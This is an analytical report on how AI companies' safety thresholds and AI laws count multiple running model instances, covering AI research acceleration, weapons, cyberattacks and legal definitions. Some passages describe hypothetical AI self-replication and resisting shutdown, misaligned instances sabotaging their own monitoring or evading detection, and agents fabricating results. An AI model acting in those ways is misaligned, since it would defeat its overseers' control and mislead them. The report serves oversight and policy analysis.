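Anthropic doesn't count acceleration caused by increases in headcount, compute or general productivity. A reviewer can account for training compute first, because the developer has records of it. In the 9-fold example, suppose growth reached 81-fold while computing power grew 9-fold instead of 3-fold, which means efficiency also grew 9-fold. On a log scale, both components' growth rates have doubled. Compute therefore accounts for half of the acceleration, and AI can be responsible for at most the other half.

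More staff and better ideas are harder to rule out. The timing of a speed-up helps, because hiring should speed up work as the new people settle in, while a breakthrough should give a burst of progress that fades as researchers exhaust it. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR used similar reasoning about a speed-up at Anthropic. METR ruled out computing power and concluded that hiring, new data or a breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

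Those figures do not settle whether the threshold had been crossed, because version 3.4 has two baselines. Set the old rate of progress at 1 and the new one at 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the rate without AI would be about 1.18, and twice that is 2.36. The measured rate falls short of this, although METR's interval for it runs from 1.5 to 2.8. At an 80% share, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate before it was double the rate without AI. (This treats the causes as simply adding up, and they may not, since better models also make new staff more useful.)

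People who have seen the same evidence disagree. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had probably been crossed already, as the blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it "plausible" that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed it, whereas Anthropic's August report had found no sustained doubling. Outsiders can't easily take sides because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The blogger thezvi also points out that the acceleration is clear only in data that includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

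None of this separates the effect of more instances from the effect of a better model. The threshold doesn't require that distinction, since both count as automation, but a forecast does. A speed-up that came from running ten times as many instances may stall when the developer runs out of chips, while one that came from better models may continue on the same chips. A reviewer could compare similar projects with many and few instances, ideally where the developer had allotted the instances at random, and then compare an old model with a new one at the same number of instances. Both comparisons need a log of how many instances worked on research and for how long.

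Chips are also hard to classify, because instances run on them. It is better to count chips that run AI researchers as automation, and only those used for training and experiments as compute. Anthropic's policy doesn't spell this out. If a developer bought 10,000 chips, used them all to run instances that do research, and progress doubled, a literal reader could attribute the doubling to "compute" and conclude that the threshold does not apply. A risk report should therefore report the two uses separately.

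### Acting on a forecast

The words "observe or expect" allow Anthropic to act before the speed-up appears in test results, and it seems to have needed that flexibility. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share offering, reported on 2 November 2026, that it might soon meet the threshold and had not always recognised past accelerations in time. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner reports that a further filing the next day declared the threshold met, on the basis of expected future models and the overall rate of progress.

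These statements are compatible, because the threshold concerns the pace of a series of models and the earlier one concerned a single model. Outsiders can, at least in principle, check a measured doubling, but they can check a forecast only if they have the assumptions behind it, including the planned number of instances. Here, Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or give the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish.

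### The case against OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI's second condition has no such provision for forecasts. In May 2026, the LessWrong post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argued that the condition comes too late, that OpenAI judges its own compliance, and that nobody can measure the condition.

The strongest complaint is about timing. If "several months" means six, and progress stays at five times the 2024 rate, OpenAI would have made 30 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before the condition was met. The post rounds this up to about three years. At one generation every four weeks, those six months would contain six generations of models, and OpenAI would have to halt development only after the last of them. According to the post, the rate would probably not stop at five, and OpenAI's other condition, a superhuman research scientist, would also be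 met too late, because by then the AI would already do research better than the best people.

According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, while outside groups had tested the model for biological and cyber risks. METR's work at Anthropic has since shown that an outside body can investigate acceleration if a developer gives it access, but the redactions show that the public may still be unable to check the result.

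The claim that the condition is unmeasurable is somewhat overstated. OpenAI leaves "generational improvement" undefined, and the post cites an estimate of progress in training efficiency whose 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range. But uncertainty about the normal pace matters less when the same metric is used before and after. METR's interval for Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8, leaves it unclear whether a twofold threshold has been met, but it is well below five. A fivefold acceleration would probably be visible to anyone with the internal test scores, though it would be late by the time they could see it.

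### A limit on task length

The post proposes instead that OpenAI should halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Two months is the post's estimate of how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts. The post calls the figure somewhat arbitrary and says that a concrete commitment matters more. Assuming that the time horizon doubles about every three and a half months, the post estimated that the limit was roughly two years away.

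A two-month task-length limit would give an earlier warning than a fivefold acceleration threshold, and it needs no argument about causes. But it describes a single run, so it leaves out the number of instances, which a rate-of-progress threshold includes automatically. In the test case, a single instance has a horizon of a few days at most. If testers measure only single instances, the model could stay under the two-month limit while groups of twenty do the job of every researcher in the company. The developer could then add groups until progress accelerated sharply, without changing the measured horizon.

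The limit can also err in the other direction, by halting development when AI is adding little to the rate of progress. For example, one instance might complete a two-month project but cost so much to run that the developer can afford only three instances. Halting may be acceptable in that case, since costs tend to fall, but the limit and the rate still measure different things.

A drafter could fix the proposal by specifying the number of instances and the budget, as in "the longest task that any group of up to 100 instances completes half the time, within a stated budget". That would still miss work that can be divided into many short tasks, so a task-length limit works better alongside a rate-of-progress threshold than as a replacement for one.

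None of the commenters on the post mentioned the number of instances. One wanted to stop immediately, arguing that each new model makes a pause harder. Someone who replied agreed that this would be ideal but thought a line set in the future would be more politically acceptable.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for common measurements across developers in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI later proposed capability limits based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also does not capture gains from running more instances,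 because ten thousand copies of a model have the same perplexity as one.

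## Reading thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and misaligned systems, and the legal definitions

Thresholds outside AI research don't use human staff as the standard of comparison, and their units vary more. Most weapons thresholds concern what one person or group could do with a model. OpenAI's cyber thresholds mix several units. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, depends partly on how heavily people rely on such systems. Lawmakers have mostly used harm, training compute or numbers of users. None of these thresholds or legal definitions includes a number of instances.

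### Weapons and the people who might use them

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as people with an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly covers a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", enough for them to create a known biological or chemical threat. The baseline is a novice with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

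The unit in both thresholds is one user or group. A novice may use several instances by opening several conversations, but is still one attacker. OpenAI describes the resulting danger more broadly, as a rise in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state groups, which depends on how many people can use the model.

Suppose a model is available to A would-be attackers and its help raises each one's chance of success from b to u. The expected number of extra successful attacks is A(u − b). With ten attackers and a rise from 0.1% to 1%, the expected number of successes goes from 0.01 to 0.1. If wider access brings ten times as many attackers, the expected number reaches 1. If each of the original ten attackers runs ten instances instead, A stays at ten and only u can change. u may rise somewhat, since a second instance can catch the first one's mistakes, but extra instances giving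 advice can't buy ingredients or handle equipment. For this kind of threat, the number of users therefore usually matters more than the number of instances.

Anthropic used this reasoning in May 2025 when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its third level of security had to withstand. Anthropic's changelog says that the weapons threat involves many users with an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request) is more likely to cause this than theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights would not change the risk much. This argument is less convincing if a thief might publish the weights, because a single theft would then give everyone an unguarded copy.

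Anthropic's other weapons threshold concerns new weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The threshold resembles a replacement threshold because the model replaces an expert, but here the attacker's budget limits the number of instances.

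That limit can be high. If an instance-hour cost $10, for example, a team that spent $1 million on computing would get 100,000 instance-hours, enough to run 100 instances day and night for about six weeks. A student with $1,000 would get 100 instance-hours. A test in which one instance works for an afternoon is relevant to the student but provides little evidence about what the team could do.

How many instances an attacker can run also depends on how they get the model. Anthropic recommends that developers argue against two routes to catastrophe: use of their products and theft of model weights. A developer can limit how many instances one customer runs through its products, but a thief can run as many as their own chips allow. A single figure for instances per attacker therefore can't cover both routes.

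A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for biological and chemical threats in either of two ways. The first is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, so this condition again concerns one user. The second is by completing the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention, once connected to tools and equipment. This condition involves no attacker, and its wording fits either one instance or a group. Additional instances would also help more here than when a model only advises a user, because they could carry out laboratory work too, up to the limits of the equipment.

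Attackers can also hide a dangerous project by dividing it among many instances, in separate conversations or accounts, so that none of them looks alarming. OpenAI's list of possible safeguards partly covers this, since it includes monitoring aggregate patterns of use and stopping banned users from opening new accounts at scale. When a threshold is stated per user, the safeguards must also work per user, so a reviewer should check whether the developer's monitoring can connect a person's conversations and accounts.

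### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. This definition combines an ability that testers can look for in one instance with an effect on the volume of attacks, which depends on how many instances attackers can run.

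Suppose a criminal group has five skilled hackers, each running one operation at a time, and it acquires a model and can afford 500 instances. If one instance can run an operation alone, the group can now run 500 at once, and the shortage of skilled hackers no longer limits it. If each operation takes 50 instances working together, the group can run ten. The limit is then computing power rather than skill, and reasonable readers could disagree about whether the model has "removed" the bottleneck. The High level has no cost limit that would settle the question.

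OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, partly fills this gap. Its Tier 2 for cyberattacks repeats most of the High wording but specifies substantial help to "small organizations". The unit is therefore a single group, which suggests a modest budget, though OpenAI doesn't give an amount. An attack on many victims doesn't by itself put a model in a higher tier, because OpenAI lists "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations" as an example at Tier 1, the lowest.

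A model reaches the Critical level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework if it is "a tool-augmented model" that can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The singular "a model" suggests one instance, but "many" systems could mean that one instance breaks into all of them or that a thousand instances break into a few each.

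The number of runs can determine whether a model reaches "many", unless the success rate is an average over strong and weak targets. If a run has a 2% chance of breaking each of 50 systems, 200 independent runs on each system should break about 49 of them. If the model always breaks one system and never breaks the other 49, the average is also 2%, but more runs won't break any more systems. A reviewer therefore needs the results for each target.

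When OpenAI judged that Astra had reached this level, it described the level more loosely, writing that the model can do this across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This wording makes it easier to include large groups of instances. A person could choose the targets, start a thousand instances and collect the results without guiding each step, but a strict reader of the framework might count those actions as human intervention.

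Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Its four thresholds cover the two kinds of weapon, misaligned systems and automated research. A Claude model that could break into well-defended networks would not cross any of them through that ability alone, however many instances Anthropic ran. Anthropic therefore has no direct counterpart to another company's decision that its model is "Critical" for cybersecurity.

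### Self-replication

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, included a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to keep itself running, copy itself and adapt without human help. A model that reached it would automatically have required stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities, which would only prompt further tests and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the original threshold was an attempt to have something in place while the company learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought replication at the levels it had first considered required its third level of safeguards.

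Replication is a special case because one instance's ability to copy itself determines how many instances there will be. The starting number still matters. In a simple model, each copy starts an average of R further copies before someone shuts it down. If R is below 1, the population eventually dies out. At R = 0.9, one escaped copy would lead to about ten copies in total, and 10,000 would lead to about 100,000.

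If R is above 1, the population can keep growing, but a single copy may be shut down before it spreads. At R = 1.2, one copy has about a 31% chance of starting a line of copies that survives, assuming that the number of new copies follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for random counts). With ten copies, the chance that at least one line survives is about 98%. These figures assume that shutdowns are independent, but one countermeasure might work against all copies, which would lower both figures. Even so, if one instance tries and fails to replicate in a test, a developer running thousands of instances can't rule out that some of them would succeed.

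OpenAI lists replication as a research category, meaning that it studies the area but has not set High and Critical levels for it. The definition covers a model that can survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to expand its operations, and commit illegal acts that "collectively constitute causing severe harm". The word "collectively" allows a reviewer to add up the acts of all the copies. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A single theft of $100,000 would be far below that level, but if two million copies each stole that amount, the losses would total $200 billion.

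### Misaligned systems and reliance on them

By version 3.4, Anthropic had a threshold for "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. These traits together must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where a system might influence how developers train its successors or manipulate the evidence about its own safety.

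Anthropic lists its thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and this one depends on both. Autonomy and subterfuge are abilities that testers can look for before release. Reliance and access depend on the company's decisions, so a model can cross the threshold without any change to its weights if staff give it more work. The unit this threshold applies to is closest to the whole deployment in a given setting. But Anthropic doesn't define "highly" or "extensive" with a figure, such as a number of instances or a share of the company's code.

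More instances create more opportunities for sabotage, but also more chances that someone notices an attempt and withdraws the model. That check can weaken if one group of instances writes code and another reviews it, because a tendency they share could lead the reviewers to miss sabotage. A thousand instances used as assistants under close human review may pose less danger than fifty that write, approve and install changes to the software that monitors them. Anyone assessing this threat should therefore ask about the instances' tasks and permissions as well as their number.

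OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses a different standard. Its Tier 2 for loss of control compares the model's impact with an expert human's on complex, sustained tasks, and also requires that the model can reliably evade detection. Tier 3 requires the model to outperform the most expert humans on most complex projects. These comparisons with individuals suggest that the tiers assess one instance or one group of instances, and neither tier mentions how much a company depends on the system. A model could go from occasional use to running most of a company's systems without changing tier. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

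OpenAI may be moving towards a standard that gives more weight to how models are used. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI proposed in late November 2026 that the criteria for passing a first shared capability threshold should focus on whether developers can still monitor models. A developer may be able to monitor 100 instances thoroughly but 100,000 only by sampling, so such a criterion would need to specify how many instances the monitoring must cover.

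### "Large-scale" as a trigger

Some duties begin when a developer uses a model on a large scale. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that reaches its High level for cybersecurity. Anthropic's rule on risk reports has a similar trigger, "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Neither document gives a number for "large-scale" or explains how to measure it.

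Which of two companies uses a model more can depend on the measure. Suppose a researcher at one company runs 500 instances continuously for a week, while 5,000 employees at another each use one instance for six minutes a day. The second company uses more instances, but the first accumulates more total running time.

| Measure over one week | One researcher, 500 instances | 5,000 employees |
| :- | :- | :- |
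| People using the model | 1 | 5,000 |
| Average concurrent instances | 500 | About 21 |
| Instance-hours | 84,000 | 3,500 |

The second company has far more users, but the first company's deployment runs 24 times as many instance-hours, and its instances are more likely to be working without supervision. Instance-hours and concurrent instances are probably better measures than user numbers for safeguards against misalignment, because they reflect how much the model does and how much of it happens at once.

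The word "deployment" creates another gap. OpenAI's November statement on managing risk treats sandboxed research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. A thousand agents taking a test may count as research, so a duty that starts with large-scale internal deployment might not apply to them. This gap has practical consequences, because the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during an evaluation. A reviewer should ask whether the developer counts training runs and evaluations towards "large-scale".

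OpenAI also attaches this duty only to its High level for cybersecurity. A model at the High level for self-improvement could be assisting every researcher in the company, but that level requires only security controls. A report on safeguards against misalignment may help. OpenAI lists it as a potential response to models that can act autonomously for long periods, and it would cover any model at High or Critical in any category. However, OpenAI doesn't tie the report to the scale of use.

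Anthropic's trigger requires the research to be "fully autonomous" as well as large in scale. Ten thousand instances could fall outside this wording if a few people occasionally checked their work, though the same clause also covers other internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. A risk report covers the models in use on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic has also committed to discussing internal deployment decisions made between reports, so a large project that began and ended within a few weeks should still receive some review.

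Monitoring costs give developers a reason to decide that a deployment is not yet large. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. If that overhead is proportional to use, each added instance raises the cost. Internal use also tends to grow gradually, with no particular day on which it becomes "large-scale".

A number is easier to set here than in a capability threshold, because a developer can count the instances it is running, while testers may not know how many it would take to replace a research team. A drafter could write that the duty begins at 1,000 concurrent instances or 100,000 instance-hours in any week, whichever comes first, including instances run for evaluations. Both figures are arbitrary and would need regular revision. Using both makes the limit harder to avoid, since a developer that kept to 900 concurrent instances but ran them continuously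 would still exceed the weekly figure.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities of such models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the businesses that build on a model. The definition is based on effects across the market and doesn't refer to the number of instances.

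In practice, a model enters this class mainly through its training. *Systemic risk* (Sayssa, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That number does not depend on how many instances the developer later runs.

The European Commission can also designate a model below that level, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The criteria, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, include a model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and its number of registered end-users. A model is also presumed to have a high impact on the market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This is the only figure for scale of use in the provisions examined here.

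The number of registered business users can differ greatly from the number of instances. One business might run a single instance for a few minutes a month, or 50,000 around the clock. A model that a developer uses only internally has no registered business users, even if it runs on most of the company's chips. The Commission could consider instances under "scalability", but the annex doesn't define the term or give a figure for it.

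*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study written for the Commission's research centre, proposes a way to measure reach. It doesn't represent the Commission's position. Some of the risks in the study, such as bias in a model's answers, become systemic because very many people use the model. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, the study would exempt providers with a few thousand users from reporting, while a model that reaches millions could face additional oversight. Measuring reach suits harms that grow with the number of people exposed, but it would miss a single customer running a very large group of agents.

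The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to addressing multiple instances. Its Safety and Security chapter lists sources of risk for developers to consider, including scalability (for example, through running work in parallel), the numbers of business users and end-users, and interactions with other AI models and systems. A developer that follows the chapter therefore has grounds to examine groups of instances, but the chapter doesn't specify how many instances to consider. Developers define their own risk tiers, and OpenAI's cyber and loss-of-control tiers, which it wrote partly to satisfy the code, don't mention instances.

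The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes, but it offers one way to meet the Act's binding duties for models with systemic risk. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* says those duties have applied since 2 August 2025. A year after that date, the Commission gained the power to fine developers who break them. The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026, including some of the definitions in Article 3, so a reviewer should quote from the consolidated text.

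### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several kinds of conduct, including expert-level help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the control of the developer or user. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses a similar definition that mentions deaths but not serious injuries.

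A definition based on harm includes every instance that contributes to it, inside or outside the company. The legal limits are also much lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If each instance caused $100,000 in losses, just over 10,000 instances would pass the legal limit of $1 billion, and at least a million would be needed to reach $100 billion. The same deployment could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the law without posing a risk of "severe harm" under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

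The main difficulty is the phrase "single incident". Suppose that 20,000 instances of a model each steal $100,000 from a different victim, for a total of $2 billion. If they act on one plan, or because of one malicious prompt, there is a good case for calling this a single incident. If they act separately because training gave them all the same bad habit, a developer could argue that these were 20,000 small incidents, none of them catastrophic. The statutory figures alone don't determine which reading is right, so developers should explain in their frameworks whether they group events by time, cause or contact between instances.

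A current lawsuit may not resolve the question, because a court could decide it without interpreting SB 53's definition. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta did call the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which treats the work of many agents as one incident. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found.

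SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law doesn't require these summaries to include a count of instances, but a developer could hardly assess the risk properly without one.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also defines the danger by the harm a model contributes to. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's. A reviewer should therefore work from the amended text, and expect the same question about what makes many small harms one event.

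### The provisions compared

| Provision | Unit | Number stated | What a reviewer must ask |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Anthropic, known weapons (version 3.4) | One user or group | None | How many people could get past the safeguards? |
| Anthropic, new weapons (version 3.4) | One well-resourced group | "Millions of dollars", as an example | How many instances could that budget buy, and did testers use as many? |
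| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | One novice | None | Can the developer connect one person's conversations and accounts? |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | One expert; or one instance or group with equipment | None | Which condition did the tests address? |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | An ability combined with the volume of attacks | None | How many instances does one operation take, and what do they cost? |
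| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | One instance or a group | Only "many" systems | How many runs did each target receive, and which targets fell? |
| OpenAI, self-replication (research category) | All the copies together | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | How many copies could start at once? |
| Anthropic, misaligned systems (version 3.4) | Whole deployment in a given setting | None | What work and permissions do the instances have, and who checks them? |
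| OpenAI, "large-scale internal deployment" | Whole internal deployment | None | What is the measure, and do evaluations and training runs count? |
| Anthropic, "large-scale, fully autonomous research" | Internal use for research | None | How much human checking would make the research less than "fully" autonomous? |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Outcome across the market | 10²⁵ training operations; 10,000 registered business users | How many instances do those users run, and how many does the developer run itself? |
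| EU code of practice, Safety and Security chapter | Set by the developer | None for instances | Did the developer assess work in parallel and contact between systems? |
| California, SB 53 | Outcome of a single incident | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | When do harms by many instances form one incident? |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Outcome | Figures for casualties and damage | Does the developer's framework use the amended text? |

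## Checking what the tests ran

After working out whether a threshold applies to one instance or many, a reviewer has to check which of these the tests covered. Developers and governments usually test one agent, an instance that can use tools and work through many steps. Such a test can show that a deployment is dangerous, but not that it is safe.

To make the comparison, a reviewer needs four facts about each test:

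- how many agents worked on each run;
- how many runs there were, and whether testers counted the average result or the best one;
- the budget for each run, in money, hours or tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes);
- whether the agents could communicate, through the test software or through a channel they found themselves.

The choice between average and best results can matter a great deal. The security company Irregular gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ten long attack scenarios. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The best result is more relevant to attackers, who can keep trying and may need only one success. The average is more relevant to a threshold about replacing researchers, since a model that fails about two times in five would be a poor replacement.

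### One agent and several on the same test

Developers sometimes run the same test with one agent and with several. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* reports that the model scored 83.73% on BrowseComp, the web-search test, as a single agent and 86.57% as a group. Research & Development World reports a similar gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 88.8 on one benchmark as a single model and 91.9 in a mode that hands work to subagents.

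These gains look small partly because the single agents were already close to full marks. They look larger when measured by failures. The group of Claude agents got about a sixth fewer questions wrong, and subagents recovered more than a quarter of the points Sol lost on its own. Some of the gain may come simply from extra computing power. Neither comparison shows how much a group would gain on longer work, such as a research project or a cyberattack.

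In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI generally treated the ordinary model's safety results as a good guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting that uses more computing power in parallel. It tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could materially change the risk. A reviewer should therefore check which version produced each score, even when one system card covers both.

### Anthropic's decisions on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

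Anthropic's 2025 threshold for AI research concerned the job of one entry-level researcher and left open how many instances could share that job. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 included evidence from automated research tests and a survey of staff who used the model. The tests could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic relied on expert judgement and the survey to decide that it had not. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi called this decision non-trivial and noted that Anthropic expected to treat later models, in practice, as needing the next level of protection for autonomy.

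lifearchitect (2026), in *The Memo*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, had saturated most of the tests. Its scores were so high that the tests "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out the threshold. Against this background, Anthropic admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the decision then rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They judged whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in junior employee within three months, given modest improvements to its tools or scaffolding (the software that runs a model as an agent). A program that coordinates several instances is a kind of scaffolding, so respondents could have had a group in mind. If one respondent imagined a single agent and another imagined twenty, their answers were about different systems.

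Respondents also estimated how much more productive the model made them. The estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. If all 16 gave an estimate, leaving out the 700% would lower the mean to about 115%. Each estimate covers one employee together with however many instances that employee runs. The median respondent thought the model doubled their output, but that doesn't show that the model could do the job without them.

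Sixteen people are also a small sample of a research staff. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and all of them had agreed, up to about one in six of their colleagues might have disagreed (at 95% confidence). Anthropic also used these opinions about one junior job to support a much broader claim. According to METR, Anthropic argued that because Opus 4.6 could not easily automate entry-level jobs, there was very little risk of this model, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating any kind of research and development.

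The LessWrong post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* objects that the remaining tests supported the opposite conclusion. With an experimental scaffold, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one task, well above the 300-fold mark that Anthropic associated with about 40 hours of expert work. That result shows how much the scaffold can matter, but it comes from one narrow task. A junior researcher has to do many kinds of work, and the staff survey at least covered the whole job.

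The same blogger, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (thezvi), was alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead on the basis of a survey, though he agreed with the decision and thought other developers' systems were worse. Anthropic also limited the consequences of a mistake by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

### From one agent's mistakes to the company's output

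Later decisions used different evidence. In May 2026, Anthropic supported its decision on Claude Opus 4.8 with examples of the model falling short of human researchers, including fabrication and ignored corrections. These are failings of individual agents, and a second agent might catch some of them by checking the first one's work. In the test case of twenty instances for one researcher, the group succeeds through this kind of checking. The examples are therefore good evidence that one agent can't replace a researcher, but weaker evidence that a group can't.

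In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for Anthropic's researchers and that AI had not dramatically accelerated the company's progress. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, reported no sustained doubling of the rate of progress. Both findings about progress concern the output of many instances and people, as does Anthropic's rate-of-progress threshold.

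This evidence covers only the instances that were running while Anthropic measured progress. If the company then doubles its computing power and gives all of it to AI researchers, the old measurement no longer describes its deployment. A test of one agent stays valid when the number of instances changes, but it doesn't show what they can do together. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* separates the two kinds of work, with guidance on how much automation is speeding up a developer's progress in one place and a list of METR's evaluations of individual models, including Opus 5.5, in another.

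### How OpenAI tested Astra for self-improvement

OpenAI decided in September 2026 that Astra was below its High level for AI self-improvement. That level concerns an assistant for every researcher, so it covers the whole internal deployment. The evidence was five tests that OpenAI had introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol. A dash means that OpenAI's description gives no figure.

| Test | Task | Size | Budget per attempt |
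| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Research debugging | Find real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments | 41 bugs | — |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's chips | — | — |
| NanoGPT | Speed up the training of a small language model | — | One H100 chip |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an existing small model | 12 tasks | One H100 chip, five hours |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve machine-learning competition problems | 72 problems | Up to three trial submissions |

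OpenAI refers throughout to "the agent" or "the model", which suggests that one agent worked on each attempt. However, it doesn't specify whether the agent could start subagents, and it says it tried different scaffolds "where relevant" but not which ones it used in these tests.

Astra found 32 of the 41 bugs (78.05%), each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI reports that this was below its indicative threshold for High. It also points out that success on NanoGPT doesn't demonstrate an ability to run training on the scale of its largest models. These are sensible reasons to think one agent falls short of a good research engineer, but OpenAI reports no attempt to give the nine remaining bugs to a group of agents. None of the five tests measured how much Astra had sped up OpenAI's research.

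In MLE-Bench Revised, OpenAI produced a set of strong solutions with software that uses extra computing power during a test. It then ranked Astra's solutions, produced without that software, against them. OpenAI therefore had a way to get better answers by using more computing power, but used it to set the standard, not to test what Astra could do with the same help. The software may or may not have used several agents.

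The decision could still be right. If one agent is well below the level of an assistant, a group might also be below it, or might be too expensive to give to every researcher. But OpenAI's tests don't establish either, and High has no cost limit that would exclude an expensive group.

### How OpenAI tested Astra for cyberattacks

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used much larger groups. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, but in August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. By September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

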